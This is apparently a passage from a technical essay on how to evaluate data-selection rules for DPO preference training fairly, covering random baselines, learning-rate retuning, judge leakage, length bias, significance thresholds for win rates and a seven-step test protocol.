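DPO can start making a model worse well before the model has seen the whole dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on TL;DR with seven values of beta and tested them during training (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). At low betas, the win rates of most 6.9B models peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then fell. In such a setting, a random quarter of the data, or almost any other selection of that size, could beat the full dataset.

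The random subset needs its own training run. A checkpoint from the middle of a full-data run has been trained on the right number of pairs, but if the learning rate falls during training, it hasn't had the small final updates of a finished run. Gao and colleagues test random-order DPO at intervals, which makes a comparison possible, but their main results include no model trained separately on a random half, and this weakens the comparison. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) includes such a model. It scored between the models trained on prompts with high and low preference variance, which suggests that the selection rule itself made a difference.

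The learning rate is a separate problem. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best learning rate varies with model size and that settings tuned on one training dataset don't carry over to another. The settings that Gao and colleagues chose give an idea of the scale. With the same batch size, beta and number of epochs, their best learning rate for Llama was 30 times higher on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k than on UltraFeedback, and for Gemma it was 4 times higher. The Argilla runs had only about 110 updates, compared with about 950 for UltraFeedback. (They searched different ranges for the two datasets, so these ratios are rough.)

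A tenth of UltraFeedback would also give about 95 updates at that batch size. At the full dataset's learning rate, that may be too few for the model to learn enough, whichever tenth is used. A subset with larger gradients could then give better results because it moves the model further, even if another subset would be better at a higher rate. Using the full dataset's learning rate can also bias the comparison towards the full dataset. This may have happened when Gao and colleagues trained on the easy half at the learning rate chosen for random-order DPO, though the easy half still gave better results.

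### Choosing the cut-off on the test

Gao and colleagues suggest tuning the share of pairs on AlpacaEval 2. This is reasonable for a developer who only wants a good model, but the best score then overstates the improvement. Suppose five cut-offs are equally good and each measured win rate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the five scores will be 1.7 points above the true value on average. If the developer also tries five learning rates for each cut-off, the best of the 25 scores will be 2.9 points too high on average. The score of a baseline trained once is not inflated in this way.

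This can't explain a 12-point gain over DPO on Mistral, but it could explain much of Selective DPO's smaller lead over WPO, the reweighting method. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off from curves measured on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, though they used a reward model as the judge. For Llama, they also tried five learning rates for Selective DPO and three for WPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO leads WPO by 2.7 points with Mistral and 1.8 with Llama. On Arena-Hard, which has different prompts, those leads fall to 0.3 and 1.0.

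### Related judges and longer answers

If the same reward model selects the pairs and judges the results, the trained model can score well by matching that reward model's preferences. The empty answers that Beaver preferred are an extreme case. Using two different models doesn't remove the problem if they are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can give inflated scores when it is related to the model that generated the training data.

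UltraFeedback's labels have a weaker link of this kind to the AlpacaEval 2 judge, because GPT-4 scored the dataset's answers and GPT-4 Turbo is usually the judge. Selection by validation loss could strengthen the link. It favours pairs whose labels can be predicted from the other pairs, so it may keep those that most consistently reflect GPT-4's preferences. A judge from another model family that wasn't used for labelling or selection would show how much of the gain depends on those preferences.

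Longer answers can inflate the raw win rate, but models that write longer answers don't always win more often. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) lists answer lengths for the Mistral baselines that Gao and colleagues borrowed. Models trained with CPO, another preference loss, wrote answers averaging 1,827 in length and had a raw win rate of 8.9%, while those trained with DPO averaged 1,477 and won 12.5%.

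A length-matched control gives more direct evidence. For each selected pair, the developer draws a random pair with responses of similar length to the selected pair's, then trains another model on these random pairs. If the selected pairs still produce a better model, response length can't be the whole reason. Qi and colleagues tested the longest tenth of pairs for reward models but not for DPO. The pairs selected by their rule but by none of the four rival methods had responses about 12% longer than the dataset's average.

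### How large a difference must be

Suppose a model trained on a random subset wins 161 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, or 20.0%, and a model trained on a selected subset wins 185, or 23.0%. If each comparison is simply a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 1.41 points for the first model and 1.48 for the second. If the models had answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.41^2 + 1.48^2} = 2.05$ points. A difference would have to exceed 1.96 times that, or 4.0 points, to pass the usual 5% test, so the three-point lead would not pass.

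Both models answered the same prompts, however, and some prompts are harder to win than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes the variation that the models share. Suppose the selected-subset model wins 72 comparisons that the other loses, and loses 48 that the other wins. With $b = 72$ and $c = 48$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 1.36 \text{ points}$$

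The difference now has to exceed only 2.7 points, and the lead passes. But this calculation concerns two particular models. A selection rule is useful only if it works again with another seed, so the variation between training runs has to be added. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and the developer trains $k$ models on each subset, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

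Published values of $s$ differ widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy after DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five seeds. These figures come from other tests, so they indicate only a plausible range for win rates. The table gives the smallest difference that would pass the 5% test.

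| Runs per subset | $s$ = 0.5 | $s$ = 1.5 | $s$ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When $s$ is 1.5, a three-point lead isn't enough even with five runs per subset. The thresholds also rise somewhat if the developer has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs. Comparing easy, middle and hard subsets with random pairs requires three tests instead of one, and correcting for this raises the threshold for three runs from 3.6 to 4.4 points.

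More seeds can't bring the threshold below 2.7 points, because every seed is tested on the same 805 prompts. To detect a true difference of one point 80% of the time, a developer would need about 11,600 prompts, even if every seed gave the same result. In the DPO experiments by Qi and colleagues, the hardest tenth of pairs beat random pairs by roughly one point on average.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims that five seeds give it an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but its own results contradict this. Given DPO's standard deviation in those results, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 4 points or more. ORPO, another preference loss, beat DPO by 4.1 points in the same paper, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for 19 comparisons.

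The judge and the sampling of answers add noise too. In *SGDPO* (2025), GPT scored the same answers twice, and its scores varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench, a smaller chat test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling several answers per prompt can greatly reduce the noise. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the analysis must treat each prompt as one unit. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this analysis and estimates how many prompts a test needs.

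Readers can also use the standard-error formula to find mistakes in published tables. An appendix by Pang and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.92 points for MixDPO's 36.65% win rate on Llama, but the formula gives 1.70. The appendix also lists Selective DPO's raw win rate on Mistral as 3.7%, while the main table lists 5.5%. The accompanying standard error fits 3.7%, and 5.5% is SimPO's score on Mistral, so the main table probably repeats SimPO's number by mistake. If so, Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO, which had 4.7%.

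### A test protocol

This protocol takes little compute when the selections are small. With five learning rates and three final runs for each of four subsets, a developer trains 32 models. If each subset is a tenth of UltraFeedback, the 32 runs equal 3.2 epochs on the full dataset, or a little over two hours on eight H100s at the speed that Pang and colleagues report. Running the same protocol on the full dataset would add eight epochs, so the random subset is also the baseline that needs less compute.

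1. Fix the budget before training. Give every subset the same number of pairs, updates and trial runs, and write down the cut-off and the main comparison. Count the cost of scoring as well as training.

2. Make random, easy, middle and hard subsets of equal size, and plan at least three seeds for each. Draw a new random subset for each seed, so that the results include the luck of the draw. Check that the seed really changes the training run: in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of 20 methods ended with identical losses under all five seeds.

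3. Retune the learning rate for each subset, using prompts that won't appear in the final test. Mahadik and Golebiowski found that intermediate checkpoints give an inexpensive early signal of which settings work. Don't choose by the DPO loss or ranking accuracy, since Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between either one and DPO's win rate. Then train the final models with new seeds.

4. Hold out one judge and one benchmark until every choice is final. If AlpacaEval 2 guided the tuning, report Arena-Hard with a judge from another model family. Also compare two of the models trained on random pairs with each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, where there is no true effect and any difference is noise.

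5. Report the average answer length with the raw and length-controlled win rates. If the selected subset produces longer answers, train on the length-matched random subset as well.

6. Run mathematics, multilingual and safety tests on every final model. Selective DPO's loss on GSM8K did not show in its chat win rates, and in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest win rate scored 1.5% lower on general benchmarks than the method proposed there. Mark the mathematics answers with a program that accepts any format, and include languages that are rare in the training data.

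7. Read a random sample of the discarded pairs, following the audit described earlier. If the rule is removing a whole subject along with the errors, set a separate cut-off for that subject and run the comparison again.
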